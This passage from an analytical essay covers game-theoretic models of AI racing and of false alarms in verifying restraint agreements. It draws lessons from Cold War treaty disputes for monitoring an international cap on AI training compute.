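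In the Armstrong and Emery-Xu models, each side chooses its level of safety once and can't change it after seeing what the other does. The models therefore leave out one of the main benefits of openness, which is that a side can hold back as long as its rival does and race if the rival cheats.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms whose new capabilities stay hidden from each other for a fixed period. Fudenberg and Koh find that openness does most to help the firms hold back together when the risk of disaster is moderate. If the risk is low enough compared with the profits from racing, they will not hold back together however quickly they see each other's progress. If it is high enough, they can do so however long the delay. In between, joint restraint can last only if the delay is short. Firms could then gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, even though the same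 information might have made them reckless in a single race.

Faster detection can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which a firm that stops developing can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If detection is very slow, both firms may race until there is a disaster, because neither expects its rival to notice that it has stopped in time to do the same. If detection is fast enough, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping.

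Better detection can backfire when each firm is only moderately confident that its rival would ever stop. A firm then loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Better monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once, although still faster detection restores it. Two governments planning a joint pause could avoid some of this problem by agreeing on a date, so that neither has to stop first.

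The effect of revealing a close race also depends on what the trailing side can do about it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states use a new technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, that state waits until it has caught up. If they are very hostile and the gap is small, the trailing state risks using the unsafe technology to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. So for very hostile rivals, a small gap may be more dangerous than equality, the reverse of the result in a fully decisive Armstrong race. But the states in the model know each other's capabilities, so it doesn't show what would happen if a hidden gap became public.

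A deal could change how rivals react to the gap between them. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the trailing side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap is neither very small nor very large. Rivals would therefore need to know roughly how far apart they are to tell whether such a deal is possible.

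Companies could also reduce what the loser stands to lose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the Armstrong model a promise that the winner will donate part of any enormous profits. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the companies consider money going to the chosen causes 40 percent as bad as a disaster. This reduces an enmity of 0.9 to an effective 0.56, so a lead of 0.3 supports safety of 53 percent instead of 33 percent.

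Bova and colleagues find that companies would rarely want to withdraw from such a promise after learning each other's capabilities. The promise could therefore be paired with disclosure, since it would soften the reaction to news of a close race. Its weak point is enforcement, because a company that had just built the most powerful AI in the world might be able to ignore the courts. As Armstrong and colleagues admit in a footnote, secrecy may keep a single race calmer, but it also makes it harder for rivals to build the trust that any of these agreements would need.

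## What false alarms do to an agreement

A side that monitors its rival will sometimes see cheating that isn't there. Suppose 5 percent of the parties to restraint agreements cheat in a given year. Monitoring catches 90 percent of the cheaters, but it also wrongly flags 10 percent of the parties that comply. Of 1,000 parties, 50 cheat, and monitoring flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 that comply. Of the 140 alarms, 45 are real, so a flagged party has about a 32 percent chance of having cheated.

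A second alarm raises the chance of cheating to 81 percent, but only if it is independent, meaning that whatever might have made the first alarm false would not also make the second false. Alarms from two analysts who study the same satellite photograph are not independent. Suppose the second analyst repeats 80 percent of the first analyst's false alarms and confirms 95 percent of the correct ones. The chance of cheating after two alarms is then 36 percent, only slightly higher than after one alarm.

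False alarms also add up over time. A complying party that faces one review a year has a 65 percent chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. If any alarm ended an agreement between two complying countries, the agreement would have a 12 percent chance of lasting ten years. Requiring two independent alarms in the same year would raise that chance to 82 percent, but monitoring would then catch 81 percent of cheats instead of 90 percent.

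### Why the same alarm convinces some people and not others

*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill 1991), a paper on arms control, separates the strength of the evidence from what an observer believed beforehand. The strength is the chance of an alarm if the rival is cheating divided by the chance if it is complying. Here that is 90 percent divided by 10 percent, so an alarm multiplies the odds of cheating by 9. An official who put the chance of cheating at 5 percent before the alarm would put it at 32 percent afterward. One who started at 20 percent would end at 69 percent, and one who started at 50 percent would end at 90 percent.

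These officials could argue for weeks about the photograph without any of them making a mistake, because they disagree about the rival. O'Neill points out that prior suspicion may come from real experience of the rival's goals. It may also come from a worst-case estimate mistaken for a forecast, and the alarm then seems to confirm that estimate.

Better monitoring doesn't always make an alarm more convincing. In one of O'Neill's examples, the original system flags 30 percent of violations and 20 percent of compliant behaviour, while an improved one flags 76 percent of violations and 10 percent of compliant behaviour. The rival knows about the improvement, so its chance of cheating falls from 53 to 12 percent. Because cheating is now less likely, an alarm from the improved system leaves the observer only 50 percent sure that the rival cheated, compared with 63 percent under the original. O'Neill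 was answering Reagan administration officials who wanted evidence to be as unambiguous as possible. That standard would favour the original system, even though the rival is four times as likely to cheat under it.

### Where to set the alarm

Monitoring usually produces a reading, such as a site's estimated power use, and someone must set the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed violations. The table assumes that readings follow a bell curve for each group, with a higher average for parties that cheat than for those that comply, and that the averages are far enough apart to allow the 90 and 10 percent figures used above.

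| Compliers flagged | Cheats caught | Chance that an alarm is real | Complier's chance of a false alarm in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | 15% | 97% |
| 10% | 90% | 32% | 65% |
| 1% | 59% | 76% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 94% | 1% |

The best row depends on how harmful each mistake is. If a missed violation is as harmful as a false accusation, the 1 percent line does the least expected harm of these four. If a missed violation is ten times as harmful, the 10 percent line is best, and if it is a hundred times as harmful, the 30 percent line is best. Someone who thinks a rival's secret sprint would be decisive will therefore want a sensitive alarm, and should expect most of its warnings to be false.

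This calculation treats the amount of cheating as fixed, but the line also affects whether a rival cheats. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) considers three kinds of rival: one that always violates, one that always complies, and one that would like to violate but can be deterred. Suppose that for the third kind, undetected cheating is worth 100, accepted compliance 70, challenged cheating 30, and wrongly challenged compliance 0. With the 0.1 percent line, cheating is worth 79 on average and complying 70, so the rival cheats. With the 1 percent line, cheating is worth 58 and complying 69, so it complies. If the line were so low that 60 percent of compliers set off alarms, complying would be worth only 28 and cheating 30. The rival would then go back to cheating, because it would probably be accused either way.

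Weissenberger finds that a side sure of facing this third kind of rival does best with the fewest false alarms that still deter it. At that minimum, a small mistake in setting the threshold for a challenge could remove the deterrent completely, so some margin is sensible. But a side that challenges everything is no better off than it would be without a treaty.

### Why compliers must sometimes punish each other

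When rivals deal with each other repeatedly, the best-known rule for punishing cheating is tit-for-tat, in which a side copies its rival's last move. Fearon explains in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that threats to punish cheating this way work only if both sides care enough about the future.

Economists have studied the effects of poor monitoring in cartels, groups of firms that limit their output to keep prices high. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel in which no firm can see how much the others produce. They all see the market price, which falls if a firm cheats but also if demand is weak. When the price drops below an agreed trigger, every firm produces more for a fixed time, which lowers profits, and then goes back to limiting output.

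In this model nobody ever cheats. The firms know that, so they know every low price is due to weak demand. They must still fight the price war, because if low prices had no consequences, each firm would do better by cheating. Green and Porter give a numerical example in which the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 percent of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one price war a year. They report that these numbers roughly match estimates for American railways in the 1880s.

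The same reasoning applies to a restraint agreement with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the beginning, where each side gets 1 if both hold back, 0 if both race, and 2 if it races alone. Suppose an alarm that both sides can see goes off in 10 percent of months when both comply and in 90 percent of months when one cheats, and each alarm leads to a fixed period of racing.

| Months of racing after an alarm | Average monthly payoff from complying | Average monthly payoff from cheating |
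|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A one-month suspension is too short to deter cheating, but two months is enough. Ten months also works, but two honest rivals would then spend half their time racing. An outsider who saw occasional two-month suspensions might conclude that the agreement was failing, even though the suspensions were keeping both sides honest.

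Governments face more problems than cartels do. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, by Downs, Rocke and Siverson, considers how states can reduce an arms race when rivals mislead each other, intelligence is imperfect, and governments struggle to interpret events and control what happens on their own side. A trigger for an arms agreement has to allow for all of these problems, so it needs more tolerance than one that allows only for measurement error.

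Whether an agreement survives false alarms can also depend on which indicator the parties react to. *Dynamic Tariffs with Asymmetric Information* (Riezman) applies the cartel model to two countries that have agreed to keep tariffs low but can protect their industries in hidden ways. The agreement can survive if they react to the level of imports, although there will be occasional periods of high tariffs even when neither country has cheated. Cooperation fails if they react instead to the terms of trade (the price of exports relative to imports).

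### Why forgiveness helps

Strict tit-for-tat does badly when sides misread each other. Suppose each side mistakes restraint for racing 10 percent of the time and never makes the opposite mistake. After one misreading, the sides keep retaliating against each other in turn, because the rule gives them no way to stop. Further misreadings cause more retaliation until both sides race all the time.

If each side instead ignores a third of apparent violations, chosen at random, each races only about 17 percent of the time. With the same payoffs as before, each averages 0.83 per round, while a rival that always raced would average 0.67. But if each side ignored half of apparent violations, a side could average 1.00 by switching to always racing, compared with 0.91 by following the rule. A side can therefore be too forgiving, and how much forgiveness is safe depends on how tempting it is to cheat.

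### When one misreading lasts forever

These calculations assume that each side knows what its rival wants. Acemoglu and Wolitzky drop that assumption. In their repeated game, either side may be sincere or the kind that always races. The two sides take turns moving first, and the second side gets a reading of the first one's move before making its own. That reading may show racing when the first side held back, but it is never wrong in the other direction.

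In one numerical example, the payoffs are those of the assurance game, each side has a 20 percent chance of being one that always races, and restraint has a 5 percent chance of being misread. A sincere side that moves first should then hold back as long as it puts the chance that its rival always races below about 65 percent.

Suppose both sides are sincere. A holds back in the first round, but B thinks it saw A race. B's estimate of the chance that A always races jumps from 20 to 83 percent, so B races, and races again when it moves first in the next round. What happens next depends on whether A knows about the misreading.

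If A knows that B misread its restraint as racing, it understands why B is racing and thinks no worse of it. A holds back again the next time it moves first, and B has a 95 percent chance of reading this correctly. One correct reading proves that A is sincere, because racing never looks like restraint. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that two sincere sides who both see every reading eventually cooperate for good, however many misreadings they start with.

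If A doesn't know, it sees only that B raced. B may be the kind that always races, B may have misread A, or A may have just misread B. After weighing these possibilities, A raises its estimate of the probability that B always races from 20 to 72 percent. That is above the 65 percent threshold for racing, so A races too. B expected this and learns nothing from it. Neither side tries restraint again, so a single mistake in the first round causes a permanent conflict between two sides that both wanted peace.

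In the third version of the game, each side knows what its rival did last time but not how the conflict started. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this to generations of leaders who inherit a quarrel. After enough rounds, a sincere side reasons that a misreading would probably have started a conflict by now even if both sides were sincere, so it can infer little about its rival from the conflict. It therefore risks holding back, and peace returns until the next misreading. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's historical example is Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought a series of civil wars from 1851, with years of peace between them.

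The conflict is permanent partly because the model assumes that both sides care only about the current round, so neither will accept a loss now to rebuild trust. Real leaders sometimes accept such losses, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that a leader who thinks further ahead, or who makes a gesture that is hard to misread, could end such a conflict. They mention Nelson Mandela, who wore the South African rugby team's jersey in 1995, when many people still associated it with apartheid. The model also leaves out missed violations, so it shows the harm from being too suspicious but not from being too trusting.

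### Why conflict can persist when errors are rare

Kydd expected better information to make tragic conflicts rare, but in the short-memory game it does not always do so. The next table again assumes a starting suspicion of 20 percent and shows how often two sincere sides would be in conflict, meaning that at least one is racing.

| Chance of misreading restraint | Rounds between fresh starts | Share of rounds in conflict |
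|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 10% |
| 1% | 14 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 134 | 6% |

Errors become 50 times rarer from the first row to the last, but the share of time in conflict falls by only about a third. When errors are rare, each side has more reason to believe an alarming reading, so trust takes longer to recover after a false alarm. However rare errors become, the share of time in conflict never falls below about 6 percent. If the sides still made a fresh start every three rounds, it would be 0.2 percent in the last row.

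Reducing the original mistrust prevents more conflict than reducing errors does. With errors at 0.1 percent, halving the starting suspicion from 20 to 10 percent cuts the share of time in conflict to 3 percent, while doubling it to 40 percent raises the share to 18 percent. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that mistrust and errors have to fall together. If a government buys better satellites but still assumes the worst about its rival, it may have fewer false alarms but much longer disputes.

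### Responding to an alarm

In the opening example, a first alarm is more likely to be false than true, so it is a good reason to investigate but a poor reason to start racing. Suppose the two sides have agreed to an inspection after any alarm, and that the inspection detects 90 percent of real violations and wrongly flags only 1 percent of compliers. If the inspection confirms the alarm, the chance of cheating rises from 32 to 98 percent. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5 percent, its level before the alarm. O'Neill gives the example of drilling for radioactivity where earthquake sensors have picked up a possible nuclear test.

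Consultation gives a real cheat more time to build a lead. A deadline would limit this, as would a rule that the suspected activity must stop during the talks.

Research on cartels complicates the case for graduated responses, which become more severe as the evidence gets stronger. Green and Porter mention that firms could make a price war longer when the price falls further. But Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, found that the firms in that model need only two levels of output to do as well as possible, one for cooperation and one for punishment. In a passage quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), Pearce explains that milder punishment has to follow a wider range of signals to deter cheating, and that a wider range is worse at telling good behaviour from bad.

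That result counts against imposing mild sanctions after every doubtful reading. It applies less well to questions and inspections, which gather evidence rather than punish. It also comes from a setting where even the harshest price war ends on schedule. A full-speed AI race might not, because one side might by then have built something the other could not ignore. This risk is a good reason to ask for an explanation after one alarm and to suspend the agreement only after independent confirmation.

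If a side tells its rival what monitoring has shown, both know about any misreading. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game, that shared knowledge makes the difference between lasting conflict and eventual cooperation. Sharing the reading also makes threats more believable. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe related work by Wolitzky on "tripwires", agreed limits that trigger a response. If only one side can see that its rival has apparently crossed the line, it is tempted to do nothing because it expects the reading to be a mistake, and the rival can then push further. If both see the reading, ignoring it would visibly weaken the agreement. But a detailed account of the evidence could show a cheat how to hide better next time.

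In an agreement with several parties, an alarm may also point to the wrong one. In another model that Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe, blaming the wrong party is worse than missing the violation. If the others blame B for what A did, A escapes punishment and they become less willing to believe later evidence against B, so both A and B have more reason to cheat.

The two sides can share a reading without publishing it. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) extends the short-memory game by letting a side that thinks its rival raced send a private reassurance, at some sacrifice to itself. This makes conflict between sincere sides less likely to start, but no shorter once it does. If such messages sometimes leak, a success can lead to permanent peace and a failure to permanent distrust. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore prefer private channels unless one visible success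 would lead the public to forgive past conflict.

Rivals would do best to settle these procedures before the first alarm, because afterwards each will know which rule helps it. This may take time. Fearon argues that the longer states expect an agreement to last, the more they gain from favourable terms and the longer they may hold out for them. A one-year pause might be easier to negotiate than a permanent limit, but a state that cheated would also have less future cooperation to lose.

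## Disputed evidence of cheating, in past agreements and in AI

Governments rarely know how often their own monitoring gives false alarms. Between 1976 and 1999, the United States accused or suspected the Soviet Union or North Korea of cheating in four disputes over ambiguous evidence. It was right about one, a radar in Siberia. In the other three, the main evidence looked much weaker once checked.

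### Soviet test yields

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to a yield (explosive energy) of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union observed the limit from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Nobody can predict a yield exactly, so the two sides allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

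US analysts estimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests from seismic waves recorded abroad. They based their formula on American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the waves' energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is on cold, old rock that transmits the waves strongly, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American test of the same yield. American scientists had known about this kind of error since the 1960s. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska (van der Vink and Paine, 1993, *The Politics of Verification*).

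In 1976 the US Air Force began reporting Soviet nuclear tests well over the 150-kiloton limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. A year later the Air Force's scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed a correction for geology, but it chose one about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any test. Analysts apply the correction on a logarithmic scale. If the rock made Soviet tests look three times as large as they were, a legal test of 150 kilotons would still look like one of 260 after half the correction.

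From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. A newspaper column, *U.S. Can't Tell if Russia Cheats on Test Ban*, cited unnamed sources who counted at least 11 tests over the limit since 1978. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact. But Gordon (1986) reported that by July 1986 the CIA had decided that earlier estimates were too high and had changed its method.

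Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the evidence in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). Only about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had a best yield estimate above the 150-kiloton limit, and the same method put about as many American tests over it. If a country tests right at a limit, random error alone will put about half of the estimates above it.

Some officials treated uncertainty in the estimates as a chance for a rival to cheat. The government described its estimates as accurate to a "factor of two", meaning that 95 percent of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of reading 150 or lower. A 200-kiloton test would read as within the 150-kiloton limit about 21 percent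 of the time, and the chance of three such tests all doing so was less than 1 percent.

This reasoning applies only to random errors. The geological error raised every Soviet reading, so ten alarming readings were not ten independent pieces of evidence of cheating. Combining three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, would narrow the random error to a factor of 1.5, but it would not remove an error that all three shared. Analysts needed Soviet explosions of known yield to remove that shared error.

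Better geological data, new methods and on-site measurements, including a joint experiment in 1988, eventually brought the estimates down. In September 1990 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence ruled out any major violation in its report *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty*. It thought the evidence fitted either full compliance or a few slight breaches, and it doubted that slight breaches would have had any military purpose.

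The dispute had lasted 14 years. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay it. Both were critics of US policy. Van der Vink had also directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so that study and their account are not independent sources. But the Senate committee, which had access to classified evidence, also found no sign of serious cheating.

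### Yellow rain

Treaties of 1925 and 1972 ban the use and possession of biological and toxin weapons. In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies in Laos and Cambodia. Many of the witnesses were Hmong refugees. The Hmong are a highland people of Laos, and some had fought for the CIA. Witnesses described aircraft spraying a yellow liquid that killed people and animals. They handed over leaves with yellow spots, and a University of Minnesota laboratory reported toxins in some of the samples.

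In January 1982 a British government scientist examined a sample of the alleged poison under a microscope and found mostly pollen. American intelligence analysts suggested that the weapon's makers had added pollen to help keep the poison in the body, and one called it a "very clever, clever mixture" (Meselson and Robinson, 2008, *The Yellow Rain Affair*). A Yale zoologist then identified the spots as honeybee droppings. In 1984 he, Meselson and a Thai bee expert watched wild bees in Thailand drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more, flying too high to be seen easily. Villagers in eastern China had mistaken a shower of bee droppings for poison in 1976 and had also called it yellow rain.

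A US Army laboratory tested 251 samples from the sites of alleged attacks and found none of the toxins. British, French and Swedish government laboratories found none either. Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had broken down before these tests. *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) cites a US Navy finding that they disappear from a leaf's surface in less than a week. Meselson and Robinson answer that the pure toxins are stable and that nobody has shown they would decay under the laboratories' storage conditions.

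The Minnesota laboratory had reported toxins in nearly 40 percent of about 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims. But a 1987 US Army intelligence report listed positive results for 24 of 146 control subjects, or 16 percent. If these figures are comparable, positive results were a little over twice as common among alleged victims, and contaminated food or a dirty laboratory could explain many of the positive results.

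The early interviewers had spoken only to refugees who said they had witnessed attacks, and had asked leading questions. From 1983 a team from the State and Defense Departments rechecked the stories. A resistance leader told the team he had never seen an attack in his eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly happened. In 1985 the team reported that the information was too incomplete or implausible to support any conclusion. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) reports that the government did not publish this finding and repeated the accusation in 1987.

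The US government still had not withdrawn the charge in 2001. Tucker considers the question unresolved, partly because some of the intelligence remained secret and partly because an unknown chemical might have caused some of the illness. Meselson and Robinson had a stake in the outcome as leading critics of the charge, but the pollen and the failed laboratory tests don't depend on their judgment. The accusation of toxin warfare was probably a false alarm.

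Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, told Tucker that waiting for proof would have endangered thousands of people. Tucker suggests requiring stronger proof to punish a country than to voice concern about it.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because one deep inside could also help guide defensive missiles. In July 1983 an American satellite detected a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviets had been building it for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The radar was about 600 miles inside the Soviet border and faced north-east, across almost 3,000 miles of Soviet territory.

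Soviet officials said the radar would track objects in space, a use the treaty did not limit. A senior State Department official replied that it was the wrong kind of radar in the wrong place, and several outside specialists agreed, according to *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*. American officials were less certain about its real purpose. The Pentagon stressed that it could be an early part of a nationwide missile defence. The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) reported that CIA officials said it could give early warning of an attack and also supply data for a missile defence.

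The Soviets also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with new radars in Greenland and Britain, which Washington described as upgrades of old ones. Soviet officials conceded in an internal note of December 1986 that the Krasnoyarsk radar's direction contradicted the treaty. The following November, Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues (1987) advised Soviet leaders in *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* that, as a last resort, they could offer to dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years. When Moscow publicly made a similar offer in July 1988, its chief arms control expert still denied any violation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

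In October 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, told parliament that the radar was an open violation, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. By then the dispute had lasted six years without ending the ABM Treaty. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the two countries signed another major arms agreement during the dispute, in 1987. President Reagan's advisers were sure that the radar was illegal but disagreed about whether to declare it a "material breach", according to a 1988 memorandum by his national security adviser, Colin Powell.

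### Kumchang-ri

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. In August 1998, news reports revealed that US intelligence agencies had found a large underground excavation at Kumchang-ri. Satellites could photograph the digging but could not show what the tunnels were for. Some American analysts suspected a secret reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. North Korea denied this and at first demanded $300 million to let Americans look inside.

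An American team visited in May 1999, after months of negotiation, and found empty, unfinished tunnels. After ten months of public dispute, the State Department concluded that the site contained neither kind of plant and that its size and layout were unsuitable for a reactor. North Korea had had time to remove equipment, but it could not easily have disguised the shape of the tunnels. A second visit a year later did not change the department's conclusion.

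### How the real breach differed

In each false alarm, the accusers had seen something real, but calling it a violation meant assuming that Soviet rock behaved like Nevada's, that the yellow spots came from a weapon, or that the tunnels would house a reactor. Finding a violation at Krasnoyarsk took no such assumption, because the treaty's rule concerned where a radar stood and which way it faced, and satellites could show both. Analysts could disagree about the radar's purpose and still agree that it broke the treaty. The innocent explanation, that it was built to track objects in space, was unlikely because it was badly designed for that.

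Comparisons with cases known to be innocent helped expose two of the false alarms. In one, American tests also appeared to break the yield limit, and in the other, people who had not reported an attack also tested positive for toxins. A government that suspects a rival of cheating could make such comparisons before making an accusation.

Even if one accusation is disproved, the accused country may be cheating in other ways. Tucker notes that while Washington was pressing its case about yellow rain, the Soviet Union was running a massive biological weapons programme in breach of the same 1972 treaty. Defectors later exposed the programme. North Korea, too, was seeking equipment to enrich uranium for weapons around the time the Americans were inspecting empty tunnels.

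### Signs of cheating on an AI limit

A cap on the compute used to train any AI model would be more like the limit on test yields than the rule on radars, because observers would have to infer a quantity they can't see. The table lists some signs that might cause alarm.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Test that would separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained power demand | a factory, inefficient cooling, or chips that serve customers | compare the site's electricity meters with a count of its chips and other equipment |
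| Missing chips | breakdowns, resale or poor records | check a random sample of serial numbers against the normal rate of loss |
| A sudden jump in capability | a better algorithm, imitation of a rival's model, or training on the test | retest the model on new private tasks, then repeat the claimed method in a small supervised run |
| Researchers who stop publishing | commercial secrecy or a move to product work | interview them, and see whether colleagues in less sensitive fields have also gone quiet |
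| Heavy computing labelled as serving customers | real demand | compare the workload with customer traffic and bills, and rerun a random sample of requests |

The power test could go wrong in the same way as the seismic estimates. An observer who assumes that each chip and its cooling use one kilowatt, when they actually use two, will estimate twice as many chips as there are at every site, and checking more sites will not reveal the mistake.

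In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he correctly concluded that the Americans were keeping it secret. He wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project. A similar silence from AI researchers is much weaker evidence of a hidden project, because commercial secrecy is already common in AI.

Negotiators could avoid some disputes by copying the radar rule. They could require both countries to register every site with more than a certain number of AI chips, so that an unregistered site would break the agreement whatever it was used for. A registered site could still run a forbidden job.

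### Error rates

No agreement has yet limited AI training, so there are no monitoring records to show how often checks raise false alarms or miss violations. For some checks, though, researchers can calculate the expected rates under stated assumptions.

Suppose an honest company has lost track of 0.5 percent of its chips, and a cheat has lost track of the same share and hidden another 1 percent. Inspectors pick 1,000 serial numbers at random from each company's records and ask to see the chips. They should find about 5 missing at the honest company and 15 at the cheat. If they flag any company with ten or more missing, they will wrongly flag 3 percent of honest companies and miss 7 percent of cheats. If they treated any missing chip as a violation, they would flag 99 percent of honest companies.

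These rates depend on knowing the normal rate of loss. If honest companies actually lose 1 percent of their chips, the ten-chip rule will flag more than half of those companies. The check would also miss smuggled chips that were never in the records.

### Where AI is harder, and where it may be easier

Better algorithms can raise a model's capability without extra compute. Suppose new methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer that obeyed the cap could train a model that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start. A rival that saw only the result might think the developer had cheated, and the developer might have to reveal a valuable method to prove otherwise. Nuclear testing has no close equivalent to this problem, because a better design does not make a 150-kiloton explosion shake the ground like a 300-kiloton one.

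The same chips can both train models and run them for customers. An ordinary large training run keeps thousands of chips working closely together for weeks, while customer demand usually rises and falls during the day. But developers now train reasoning models partly by having them generate huge numbers of answers and learn from the best ones. From outside, much of that work looks like serving customers.

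AI also leaves less time to settle a dispute. A site with 100,000 chips, each working as fast as the ones that trained DeepSeek V3, could match the training compute of xAI's Grok 4 in about six months, or in two months with chips three times as fast. An inquiry that took ten months, as the one over Kumchang-ri did, could end after the forbidden model was finished. Ten months is also longer than most published estimates of the American lead over China.

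In other respects AI may be easier to monitor. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and the largest training runs need a lot of power and equipment, which are hard to hide. Inspectors could also rerun part of a recorded computation and check for nearly the same result, whereas investigators could not repeat a Soviet explosion or an alleged attack in Laos. Such a check would work only if the developer kept honest records and listed all its computing.

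Rivals could also measure some of a monitoring system's error rates before relying on it. They could run a mix of training and customer jobs in a secret order and ask the monitors to identify each one. These trials would help calibrate AI monitoring, as explosions of known yield did for seismic monitoring, provided that the test jobs resembled the ones a cheater would run.

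## Proving compliance and giving reassurance are different tasks

Even monitors who never made a mistake would learn only what they set out to check. Compliance verification tests whether a rival is keeping a particular rule, but leaders deciding whether to stay in a restraint agreement also want to know how dangerous the rival is. Openness meant to ease that worry is called reassurance transparency. A side can succeed at either task and fail at the other.

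Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations. A company in country B finds a training method that needs only a fifth of the usual compute, and uses it in a run just under the cap. Inspectors correctly report that B has complied. But the model is as capable as one that would have needed almost 5 × 10²⁶ operations with the methods available when the two countries chose the cap, so country A now has more reason to be afraid. Conversely, if B secretly used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a weather-forecasting model, it would break the rule without becoming much more dangerous.

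Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They write that even if a state can prove that a model used fewer than a set number of operations, somebody still has to work out whether that limit addresses the danger.

Inspectors can stop once they know whether a country has kept the rule, without having to trust its intentions. A fearful rival has no such stopping point, because any remaining secret might hide a threat. Costly signals can ease fears about a country's aims, but news about capabilities may increase fear if it shows that the rivals are nearly level.

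### When a side's own intelligence is enough

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals so seldom agree to limits that would save both of them money. In their model, A monitors B, which could secretly arm. In each period A can offer B a share of whatever they are disputing, or it can start a war or an arms race. Under an agreement, A makes more generous offers and B does not arm. If A has only its own intelligence to rely on, the agreement holds only if:

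δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W* − *V*)

- δ is how much a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth now.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds.
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- *S* is what the two sides together gain from the agreement, compared with its collapse.
- *k* is what one period of secret arming costs B.
- *W* is what B can expect once it has armed, and *V* is what it can expect if the agreement collapses before then.

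The left side is what B risks by cheating. B loses the benefits of the agreement if A detects the attempt, and also if the attempt succeeds, because A then sees the new weapons. The right side is B's expected gain from arming, minus the cost.

Suppose δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, *k* is 0.2, *S* is 1 and *W* − *V* is 8. The right side is then 0.56 and the left side is 0.095 + 0.855τ, so A must detect cheating at least 54 percent of the time. The required rate depends heavily on how much B would gain. A would need to detect 10 percent of cheating if *W* − *V* were 4, and 99 percent if it were 12.

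Above about 12.1, even perfect detection would fail in this example, because B has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding before A can respond. Coe and Vaynman mostly avoid this problem by assuming periods are short, so B can achieve little before A reacts. That assumption is reasonable for battleships, which take years to build, but less safe for AI if a few weeks of secret work could produce a decisive advantage.

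### When inspections reveal too much

B can raise τ by letting inspectors in, but they may learn things that would help A in a war or an arms race. Let *g* be the resulting improvement in A's prospects. If the two sides would otherwise be in open conflict, Coe and Vaynman's further condition for an agreement with inspections simplifies to:

δ(*S* − *g*) ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W* − *V*)

With the original numbers, *g* can be at most 0.41. Above that, no division of the benefits could both stop A from exploiting what it had learned and stop B from expelling the inspectors and arming.

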